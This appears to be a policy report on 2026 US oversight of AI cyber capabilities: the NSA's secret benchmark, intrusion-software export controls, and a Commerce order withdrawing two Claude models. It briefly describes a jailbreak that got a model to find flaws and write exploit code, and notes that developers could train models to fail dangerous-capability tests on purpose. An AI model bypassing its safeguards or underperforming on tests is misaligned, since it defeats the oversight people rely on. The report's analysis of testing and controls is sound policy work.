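Four weeks after CAISI's announcement, the President created a separate testing programme in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, makes the main decision. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmark does not cover biological, chemical or nuclear knowledge. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), the order was a response to models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which could find and exploit software flaws far faster than people.

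A model that crosses a threshold on the benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". These organisations get the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

| Who | What the order gives them |
|---|---|
| NSA director | The decision on which models are covered, after consulting other officials |
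| Commerce Department, through NIST | A consulting role; the order does not name CAISI |
| Developer | A way to ask whether its model is covered, and assessments "as appropriate" |
| Outside researchers | Assessments "as appropriate" |
| Trusted partners | Early access to covered models, with no published criteria for who qualifies |
| Congress and the public | No required report |

The phrase "as appropriate" lets officials give a developer a detailed account of what its model did, or tell the developer only that the model is covered.

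David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, wrote that the framework was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change" in cyber capability. He confirmed that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days for the review. In his view, the shorter period lets companies take part without delaying a launch, because they can run the review alongside their other preparations.

The order also rules out using it to create a mandatory licence for new models. Critics doubt that this has much practical effect. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, points out in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the Commerce Department restricted two Claude models ten days after the order, on evidence that the government has not published. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the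 government's request, and in July the administration approved a broad launch. Both events came before the framework was complete, so they don't show how it operates, but a developer deciding whether to volunteer will remember them.

### Unclassified but unpublished

The administration finished the framework by its August deadline but chose not to publish it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and policymakers had expected to see the details, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official told Axios that the administration did not have to "broadcast" information just because it was unclassified.

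Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would get the framework's details. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. By contrast, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that a company that hadn't been briefed might have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported critics' concern that the government could be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

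Later reports add little about how the programme works. In late August, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA had taken a key role but that its deputy director had not named the participating companies. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). It remained unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) asked whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, a question that matters to UK AISI, the British testing institute. It is still unclear how many models the NSA has assessed and which it has designated as covered.

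In December 2026, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that six companies had agreed, under a separate White House accord, to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models. This may provide some outside checking of the companies' models, but nobody yet checks the government's test.

### Should CAISI or the NSA lead?

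The June order started an argument inside the administration about who should test models. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times, reported that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. White House officials also told it to remove the May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally.

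Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, wanted security to count for more in model evaluation. Other officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI sided with CAISI and called for more resources for it. Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, said the centre could do sophisticated testing and had relationships with the leading companies. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome, since a developer might well prefer a familiar civilian tester to an intelligence agency that could slow its releases.

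The NSA spies on foreign networks and defends American ones, so its staff know attack methods that no public test contains. CAISI could share its findings with the public and other researchers, but analysts quoted in the Journal thought this unlikely to continue if security agencies took more control. It would be sensible for the NSA to run the part of the test that depends on secrets and for CAISI to run and publish the rest. The two can evidently work together, since in October 2026 they and the government's cybersecurity agency jointly published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents get out of control during training or testing, as the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes.

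That document was general guidance, though, and did not report how any model had performed. By then the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described it as a tiny division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The NSA thus makes the formal decision on cyber capabilities, and the civilian body has lost much of the openness that was its main advantage.

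### What does a secret test gain?

A secret test is harder to game. Public questions tend to end up in training data, so a high score may reflect memory more than ability. When a test measures dangerous capabilities, the developer may also want a low score, and could get one by training the model to fail those exact questions. Withheld questions help to detect this. If a model does badly on the public questions but well on similar ones that its developer has never seen, it still has the dangerous knowledge. The WMDP benchmark allowed a comparison like this because some of its questions had been withheld.

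But those questions were private, not classified, so nobody needed a clearance to use them, and the team could have shown them to a trusted critic. Wanting to stop developers from training to the test is therefore not enough reason to classify it.

Classification is useful when the test depends on knowledge that the state has good reason to protect, such as an unfixed flaw in widely used software. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, sharply criticizes the June order but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. A private test written by people without clearances couldn't provide this benefit. The benefit applies to the questions and the detailed results, but it is much less clear why it would apply to the rules for taking part, or to everything CAISI used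 to publish. The Journal's story gives no example of a CAISI report that helped an attacker.

### What does it cost?

A developer that is told only the result of a secret test may not know what to do about it. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticizes the framework for this reason, arguing that a hidden evaluation does not help anyone distinguish an implementation error from a problem with the model that nobody could have foreseen. The threshold measures how capable a model is, so a covered model has not failed the test, but its developer still needs to know what the testers found to decide what the public version should refuse to do.

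Suppose the NSA finds that a model can break into one type of controller used in water treatment plants, and tells the developer only that the model is covered. The developer could block every question about industrial controllers, which would also turn away the engineers who maintain them. Or it could leave its safeguards alone and hope they already address the problem. Even if the NSA shares more, the details may reach only employees with clearances, and Hickok warns that those employees may not include the people who built the model.

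The nuclear filter suggests a way round this. The NNSA translated its secrets into indicators that engineers could use without seeing the secrets themselves. The NSA could do the same for cyberattacks, but time would be a difficulty. The NNSA shared its indicators after a year of testing, while the June order allows up to 30 days of access before the first outside release. An agency could prepare most of its indicators in advance, because many methods of attack stay the same from one model to the next. It would have less time to prepare indicators for a model's new abilities, which most need attention.

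Secrecy also makes it harder to find mistakes in the test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside party with the right expertise can catch an error. It proposes that research centres with clearances check the work. A badly written test might miss a dangerous model or delay the release of a harmless one while a competitor's model goes on sale.

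There is no public evidence that the NSA's benchmark contains such errors, but secrecy would probably hide them if it did. Such errors are common. The nuclear filter, for example, raised no false alarms in testing but then mistook discussions of the news for weapons queries. Anthropic could notice and report this because it was running the filter itself. A developer whose model the NSA has wrongly designated can't examine the benchmark in the same way. Congress may not hear of the mistake either. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for legislators and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for them.

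Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests that officials keep the detailed attack tests classified but publish a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they are under review. This would help the smaller companies that nobody briefed. A screen based on computing power would be crude, because a developer can train a fairly small model to be good at hacking. One based on capability would be more accurate, but it would need a public test, which developers could tailor their models to. Neither screen would expose errors in the classified tests. The agencies could begin to address that by publishing how many models they have assessed and how often a second team reached a different result, which would help an attacker very little.

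## Are tools for testing cyber abilities controlled like hacking tools?

American export rules mostly do not control tools for testing AI models' cyber abilities the way they control hacking tools. Many companies and researchers outside the NSA's classified programme also test whether AI models can break into computers, and their tests use some of the same software and know-how as real attacks. The EAR have specific entries for such items, but governments narrowed them after security researchers objected that they covered ordinary defensive work. The narrower entries probably leave most AI cyber evaluations free of licensing, but it is harder to tell whether they cover an AI agent built to write attack code.

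### A rule written for spyware sellers

In December 2013, the roughly 40 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added entries on "intrusion software" to their control list. According to IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, the idea came from a British proposal aimed at "offensive cyber tools". A presentation on the Arrangement's *Changes made to the lists 2012–2016* classes the entries as surveillance and intelligence-gathering tools.

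Under the agreed definition, intrusion software avoids detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or defeats a device's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or make the device run instructions from outside. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013) records three new entries:

- equipment for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software;
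- software for the same purposes;
- know-how for developing intrusion software.

Intrusion software itself is not on the export-control list. The presentation explains that each instance is different, and that listing it could make any infected computer a potential export violation. A traveller could then break the law by flying abroad with a virus on her laptop.

Most of the trouble came from the definition, which describes what the software does but leaves out whether the computer's owner agreed to it. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and find weaknesses before criminals do, and some of the testers' tools do the same things as a spyware seller's. The know-how entry was worse, because a researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product will often explain to the company how someone could exploit it, and that explanation can count as know-how for developing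 intrusion software. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) called this an even bigger concern than the more widely voiced complaints about the rule.

### The American draft of 2015

Wassenaar decisions are only politically binding, and each state carries them out through its own law, as Bauer, Brockmann and colleagues explain in *The export control regimes*. The United States published its version for comment in May 2015. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) confirmed the researchers' fears by stating that the entries included penetration-testing products and that the controlled know-how included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers".

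The draft required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada and removed nearly all the usual licence exceptions. BIS would have looked favourably on exports to most foreign subsidiaries of US companies and to the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. But it would normally have refused a licence for any product that could use zero-day exploits, which attack software flaws that the maker has not yet fixed. BIS could also have demanded parts of an applicant's source code.

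Under the draft, a researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's software might have needed a licence to explain it fully to the company in private. She could have posted the same explanation online without a licence, because the EAR do not cover published information, even though attackers could then have read it before the company fixed the flaw.

BIS had asked in the draft whether the rule would harm legitimate research, and it received almost 300 comments. BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021) summarises the objections that the entries covered more than governments had intended, that the licences would burden transactions that improve security, and that the control on know-how "could cripple legitimate cybersecurity research". Privacy International, which campaigns against spyware, had cautiously welcomed the 2013 control, but its *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing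 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* also says that a clear specification is hard to write when surveillance technology resembles legitimate products.

BIS could have softened the draft, but the problem was in the text of the international Wassenaar Arrangement, so the United States went back in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate that text.

### The repair

In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement changed the controls on intrusion software in three ways. They replaced the broad wording about "operation" of and "communication with" such software with the narrower "command and control". They excluded products that only provide basic software updates. They also exempted know-how exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", which the Arrangement's *Summary of Changes to 2017 Lists* records as new definitions. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck,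 2018) credits the United States with negotiating the research exemptions.

Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, so that they can fix it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information with such people to deal with an incident. The exemption therefore depends on who receives the information and why, so the same explanation of a flaw can be exempt when sent to the software's maker but controlled when sent to someone who is only curious about it.

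The exemption covers know-how but not the equipment and software that deliver or control intrusion software. BIS dealt with those in October 2021 by creating a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*, the new rules took effect in March 2022. That was more than eight years after the original Wassenaar decision.

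The table, based on eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, shows where the exception lets people send these tools without a licence. Country Group D contains countries, including China, that raise security, weapons-proliferation or arms-embargo concerns. Subgroup D:1 covers national security, and D:5 covers arms embargoes.

| Recipient | Ordinary exports | Disclosing flaws or responding to incidents |
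|---|---|---|
| Anyone in an embargoed country (Groups E:1 and E:2) | No | No |
| Government body of a Group D country | No | No, with narrow exceptions |
| Other government body | Yes | Yes |
| Private recipient in a D:1 or D:5 country | Only financial firms, insurers, medical institutions and subsidiaries of US companies | Yes |
| Other private recipient | Yes | Yes |

"Government end user" is defined broadly here. It includes government research institutes, international governmental organisations, anyone acting on a government's behalf, and utilities and transport companies in which a government controls at least 25 per cent of the voting shares. The narrow exceptions apply to countries in both Group D and Group A:6. In 2021, BIS listed these countries as Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan. Their national incident-response teams can receive the tools for their work. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Finalizes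 Changes to New License Exception* (2022) describes a further permission for police and courts to receive digital traces of certain attacks.

Nobody may use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without its owner's permission. The 2013 definition did not include this condition.

Under the exception, a Chinese citizen working for a private company in California can usually receive these tools and the related know-how, because the limit on private recipients in Group D does not apply to deemed exports. The exception still excludes nationals of embargoed countries and anyone acting for a Group D government. A cyber-testing team can therefore include most of the foreign experts a company might have to exclude from a biological evaluation.

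Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022) notes that the exception still has no general allowance for reporting flaws to Group D governments. The 2017 exemption for know-how does apply to these governments, so an American firm could explain a flaw to the engineers of a state-owned Chinese railway, but it would need a licence to send them a controlled tool that demonstrates it.

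### What this means for AI evaluations

BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* answer practical questions from security professionals, but none about AI. Applying the answers to AI tools therefore requires some interpretation, and BIS might disagree with the results.

Most cyber evaluations run on a test harness, a program that gives the model tasks, usually in an isolated environment, and records what it does. BIS is clear that the EAR do not apply to a publicly available harness. An unpublished harness is probably outside the intrusion-software entries too if it only sets tasks and marks results. This is an inference from BIS's treatment of vulnerability scanners, which it leaves uncontrolled because they find weaknesses without exploiting them. A harness that also launches exploits by itself is closer to the controlled category, though the licence exception would let its owner share it with most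 testers abroad.

A private set of exploits (code that takes advantage of flaws) is lightly controlled. BIS says that even unpublished exploits are not on its list of cybersecurity items. They are normally EAR99, though the catch-all controls still apply, and BIS warns that military exploits may fall under the ITAR.

The notes that come with the exploits may need more care than the code. Notes that explain how to develop intrusion software are controlled know-how unless the recipient is responsible for fixing the flaw. An evaluator at another laboratory usually isn't, so the 2017 exemption would not cover sending her the notes. The licence exception would cover sending them if she worked in Britain, but probably not if she worked for a private laboratory in China. If the two laboratories intend to publish their results, the exclusion for fundamental research may apply instead.

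An agent that produces working exploit code is the hardest case, because the controlled category includes software "specially designed or modified" for the "generation" of intrusion software. A general-purpose model that can write exploits probably does not fit that description, but an agent trained further for this one task fits it much better. This is an interpretation of the text that no BIS answer confirms.

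The agent's status is also uncertain because BIS says that intrusion software that also generates or delivers other intrusion software counts only as intrusion software. Taken literally, this could put an agent that evades detection outside the list while leaving a less stealthy one on it. BIS probably did not intend this.

It is also unclear how far the term "software" in the entry covers a model's weights. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS formally removed its separate entry for advanced model weights in November 2026, completing the repeal it had announced the year before. That entry applied to a class of advanced models regardless of their purpose, so its removal doesn't show whether the intrusion-software entries cover an agent built for hacking.

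A company can avoid much of this uncertainty by running the agent from the United States. BIS says that running penetration-testing software from an American server is not an export, even when the client is overseas. The same reasoning should apply to an agent that tests a foreign client's network from California, provided that the client has agreed. But the company could need a licence to download the software onto the client's network first, or to send the client controlled know-how that the agent has written.

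BIS may also become less willing to leave remote use uncontrolled. It used to advise that renting out computing power was not subject to the EAR. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November rule as a significant exception to that advice. The rule concerns advanced chips, not testing tools, but it shows that BIS can depart from its earlier advice.

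A report to a foreign software maintainer is the easiest case. BIS says that a researcher needs no authorisation to send an exploit privately to a vendor outside the United States, even if neither of them will ever publish it. She can also include the know-how behind the exploit if the purpose is to help the vendor fix the flaw. This guidance does not distinguish between flaws found by people and flaws found by AI agents, so AI-written reports should be treated the same way. Embargoes and sanctions still apply.

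Training falls between these cases. Exercises that teach people to find and fix flaws may qualify for the exemptions. In one of BIS's examples, an American plans to train a private partner's security staff in a D:1 country. She needs a licence because a few local officials and their consultants will also attend. She wouldn't need one to train the private staff alone. An AI laboratory that invites foreign testers to watch its agent at work should therefore check whether anyone attending is a government official or a consultant to one.

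### Do the controls hurt defenders more than attackers?

Security researchers have long complained that controls restrict only the people who obey them. They raised the complaint again in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted two Claude models after a report of a way around the safeguards on one of them. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* describes an open letter in which researchers called the restriction a unilateral disarmament of Western defenders and wrote that other models, including a Chinese one, had comparable abilities. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported a related worry that Chinese developers and state-backed hackers were unlikely to give up similar tools.

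The letter's two main claims weaken each other somewhat. If other models are nearly as good as the best one, neither attackers nor defenders lose much when the government restricts it. The complaint is stronger if small differences between models matter more to defenders, because they have to find every serious flaw while an attacker may need only one. That is plausible, but the letter's list of comparable models doesn't show it.

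Those who favor controls on security grounds reply that the same material can help attackers. BIS justified the 2021 controls by saying the tools could be used for espionage or to disrupt networks. *'Dangerous' AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* makes a similar point about AI, citing Anthropic's own warning that Mythos can work out how to exploit flaws as well as find them for defenders to patch. The White House was also worried about Chinese access to Mythos, according to a Semafor report cited in The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*.

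Both sides are right about the material, so the 2017 repair distinguished defensive from offensive know-how by who would receive the information and what they would do with it, rather than by its content. This works well for a report, which has a named recipient who can fix the flaw, but less well for a model with millions of users. The model's developer often can't tell whether the person asking about a flaw maintains the software or wants to attack it.

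## What did the 2026 export order on two Claude models do to safety work?

The order barred foreign safety researchers from Anthropic's two most capable models for up to 18 days. It covered both Anthropic's own foreign employees and outside testers such as UK AISI. There is little public evidence about which tests it interrupted. Anthropic now coordinates with the American government over who gets its strongest models, which may be a longer-lasting effect of the order. In September 2026 the company released one of these models without first giving it to UK AISI, though nobody has confirmed a connection to the order.

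### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including filters that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that use its models to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

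The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. that Friday. It ordered Anthropic to cut off access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own foreign-national employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, adds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and required an individually validated licence for any export, including a deemed export.

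Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from every customer within hours.

Two weeks later Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5 only. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the second letter, which lifted the licence requirement for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 American institutions were approved.

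On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. His announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. In export control, diversion means an item reaching someone who should not have it.

| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
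| 9–12 June | The general public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | The general public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with other partners to follow |

The last row shows that ending the controls did not immediately restore all access. Export rules no longer kept Mythos 5 from Glasswing's international partners, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to expand access to them.

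### How serious was the flaw?

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a prompting method that bypasses a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Officials described a much more serious problem. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls. The article, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, also reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

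A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. The source said officials gave no details in their first call and asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The two sides may be describing the same refusal, since Anthropic could have been willing to fix a flaw but unwilling to withdraw a product that evening without being given details.

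The published evidence on the technical question favours Anthropic, but most of it comes from the company itself. When Anthropic gave other models the same task, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

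The government has not published evidence for its view. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", as S&P Global (2026) reported. When members of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, which the department had judged too weak to leave in place.

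There was still a reasonable case for acting quickly. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argues that if users could easily jailbreak Fable 5, it could present a national security risk large enough to justify intervention if it were any other technology. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Since Fable 5 is the same model behind safeguards, a jailbreak that removed them completely would have given those abilities to the general public. Officials who believed this had happened could not wait weeks for testing.

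The choice of an export control is harder to defend. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal in Ohio, whose use of the models would not fall under export law. The order stopped him only because Anthropic couldn't tell him apart from a foreigner.

### The new filter

Anthropic trained a new safety filter to block the behaviour in the Amazon report, and says that it blocks that technique in "over 99%" of cases. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9 per cent, which does not appear in Anthropic's post. Anthropic's wording could describe a filter that lets through almost one attempt in a hundred or only one in a thousand.

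Anthropic does not say how many attempts its figure is based on. The figure covers only one technique, so it does not account for jailbreaks that nobody has reported yet. Anthropic adds that when the technique does get through, the model's answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

The new filter is an improvement, but it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic does not say how much more often. When the filter blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

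Anthropic had already set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin to make harmful ones less likely to slip through. It says the Amazon technique got into that margin but did not reach the dangerous abilities behind it. The fix therefore widened the protection around something that, by the company's own account, was not dangerous. Much of the burden falls on defenders, and CyberScoop notes that some security professionals had complained about blocked defensive work even before the change.

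News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (24 June 2026) is almost certainly wrong to state that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 the previous week with "nationality-based access controls". Fable 5 was still offline on 24 June, and the letter of 26 June left the restrictions on it in place. Anthropic's post of 30 June describes a return to users worldwide and mentions no nationality checks. The claim may come from legal advice given at the time, such as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, which told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed such checks.

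The episode also exposed a gap in how companies and governments talk about jailbreaks, because they had no agreed scale for how bad one is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have started to draft one. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How much does it add to what an attacker can already do with other tools?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
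- How easily can somebody find out about it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first question, but officials would probably have scored it high. A shared scale would have shown both sides which test to run, though it would not have settled the disagreement.

Such a scale could also matter to the people who look for jailbreaks. In June, a report of one flaw led to the withdrawal of a product used worldwide. A tester who depends on a developer's goodwill for access might hesitate to send the next report to the government, and a developer might hesitate to invite more testers. There is no public evidence that either has happened, and Anthropic instead opened a programme through which outside researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5.

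### Does using a model count as exporting it?

The letter relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither obviously supports an order covering every foreigner. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it odd that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries and then restricted all foreign nationals. The letter did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models enabled. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services,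 but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

A more basic problem is that Claude's customers never receive the model. They send questions to Anthropic's servers, which run the model and send back answers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, an analysis for Lawfare, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things the government might be treating as the export.

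The model's weights best fit an export control, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would affect only foreign employees with access to them. Rozenshtein points out that this might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The government could instead be controlling the models' answers, which might contain controlled know-how about tools for cyberattacks. This theory avoids the problem of release, because the user does receive the answer. But it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters were failing to block such answers, which was the point in dispute. The Harvard essay adds that the letter names the two models rather than particular answers, and that answers nobody has requested yet give at most potential access to technology.

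The broadest theory is that any use of the model is an export. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. BIS still has all three on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power. The bill is some evidence of that but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

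Commerce's best argument may be that access allows distillation. If a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it enough questions, giving the rival access gradually hands over the technology. The Harvard essay replies that engineers can also work backwards from a program's object code to its source code, with difficulty, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. The comparison is useful, but the government's argument would be stronger if distillation became cheap and reliable.

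Anthropic might also have argued that Fable 5 was exempt as widely distributed software, a defence the Harvard essay calls plausible. But this would have been awkward to combine with the argument about remote use, because if customers never receive the software, it is hard to say Anthropic has distributed it to them.

On these arguments, the government's claim was strongest against Anthropic's foreign employees and weakest against ordinary foreign customers. The people Commerce could most clearly exclude under export law therefore included the researchers who could improve the safeguards.

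No court has ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for litigators and employs developers in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority. Legion also argued that losing Fable 5 had done it "irreparable and existential" harm, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. It voluntarily dropped its claims after the government withdrew the order, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*.

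BIS still has the power. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know it has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary process in the President's order of 2 June. He also confirmed that the June letter had no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but an "is informed" letter does not need their approval, so nobody outside the Commerce Department had a formal chance to ask how the order would affect allied testers.

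### Who lost access?

The order's wording makes it clear who lost the right to use the models, but much less clear what work stopped. The table draws on Anthropic's two posts, the letter of 26 June and a comment from the British foreign-affairs institute Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

| Group | What the sources document | What remains unknown |
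|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's foreign employees | The order barred them from both models, and the second letter readmitted them to Mythos 5 | How many worked on safety, and what they had to stop |
| UK AISI | It tested Fable 5's safeguards before release, and the order covered it as a foreign body | Whether it was testing either model on 12 June |
| European Union | Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June, and it lost that access days later | Whether anyone had started testing |
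| Private testing firms | Several tested Fable 5's safeguards before release | Which were foreign, and whether any American ones kept special access |

The relief of 26 June let Anthropic's foreign employees work with Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but did not lift the restriction on Fable 5, even though the jailbreak was a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. Read literally, the letters allowed a British engineer at Anthropic to use the more dangerous version but not to test the filter meant to make Fable 5 safe. Anthropic trained that filter during those weeks, but has not disclosed whether foreign employees took part or whether it had to reorganise the team.

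The company could have applied for licences for individual researchers. But a licence often takes a month or more, so most applications would probably still have been pending when the order ended. In the second letter, Commerce exempted a whole group of employees in a single sentence. It could have done so on the first day if officials had thought of it or had trusted the company enough.

The interruption at UK AISI was probably short. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute was running cyber evaluations of Mythos 5 in July, so any gap caused by the order can have lasted only a few weeks. Even a gap that short can matter, because UK AISI's staff already knew Fable 5's safeguards from testing them before release and could have given a second opinion on the Amazon report while the two American sides were arguing about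 it.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited longer, and began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks between Anthropic and the EU. The order directly accounts for at most 18 days of that delay. It may also have slowed the talks, but they had begun weeks before June, so the rest of the delay could have had other causes.

The best-documented loss was to cyber defenders. Every Glasswing partner lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. CEPA, a Washington think tank, and the researchers behind the open letter both argue that the order hurt defenders. How much it hurt them is unclear, because the company withdrew the models three days after releasing them, and few defenders can have come to depend on them in that time.

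Semafor reported that American officials were also worried about Anthropic releasing Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, and that they apparently had a South Korean telecommunications company in mind. That security concern would justify checking each partner, and an allied government's testing institute would be among the easiest to clear.

### Why did UK AISI not get Mythos 5.1?

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026, and UK AISI had not tested it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that comparable American organisations did get the model. It was the first time a company had withheld a major model from UK AISI before launch.

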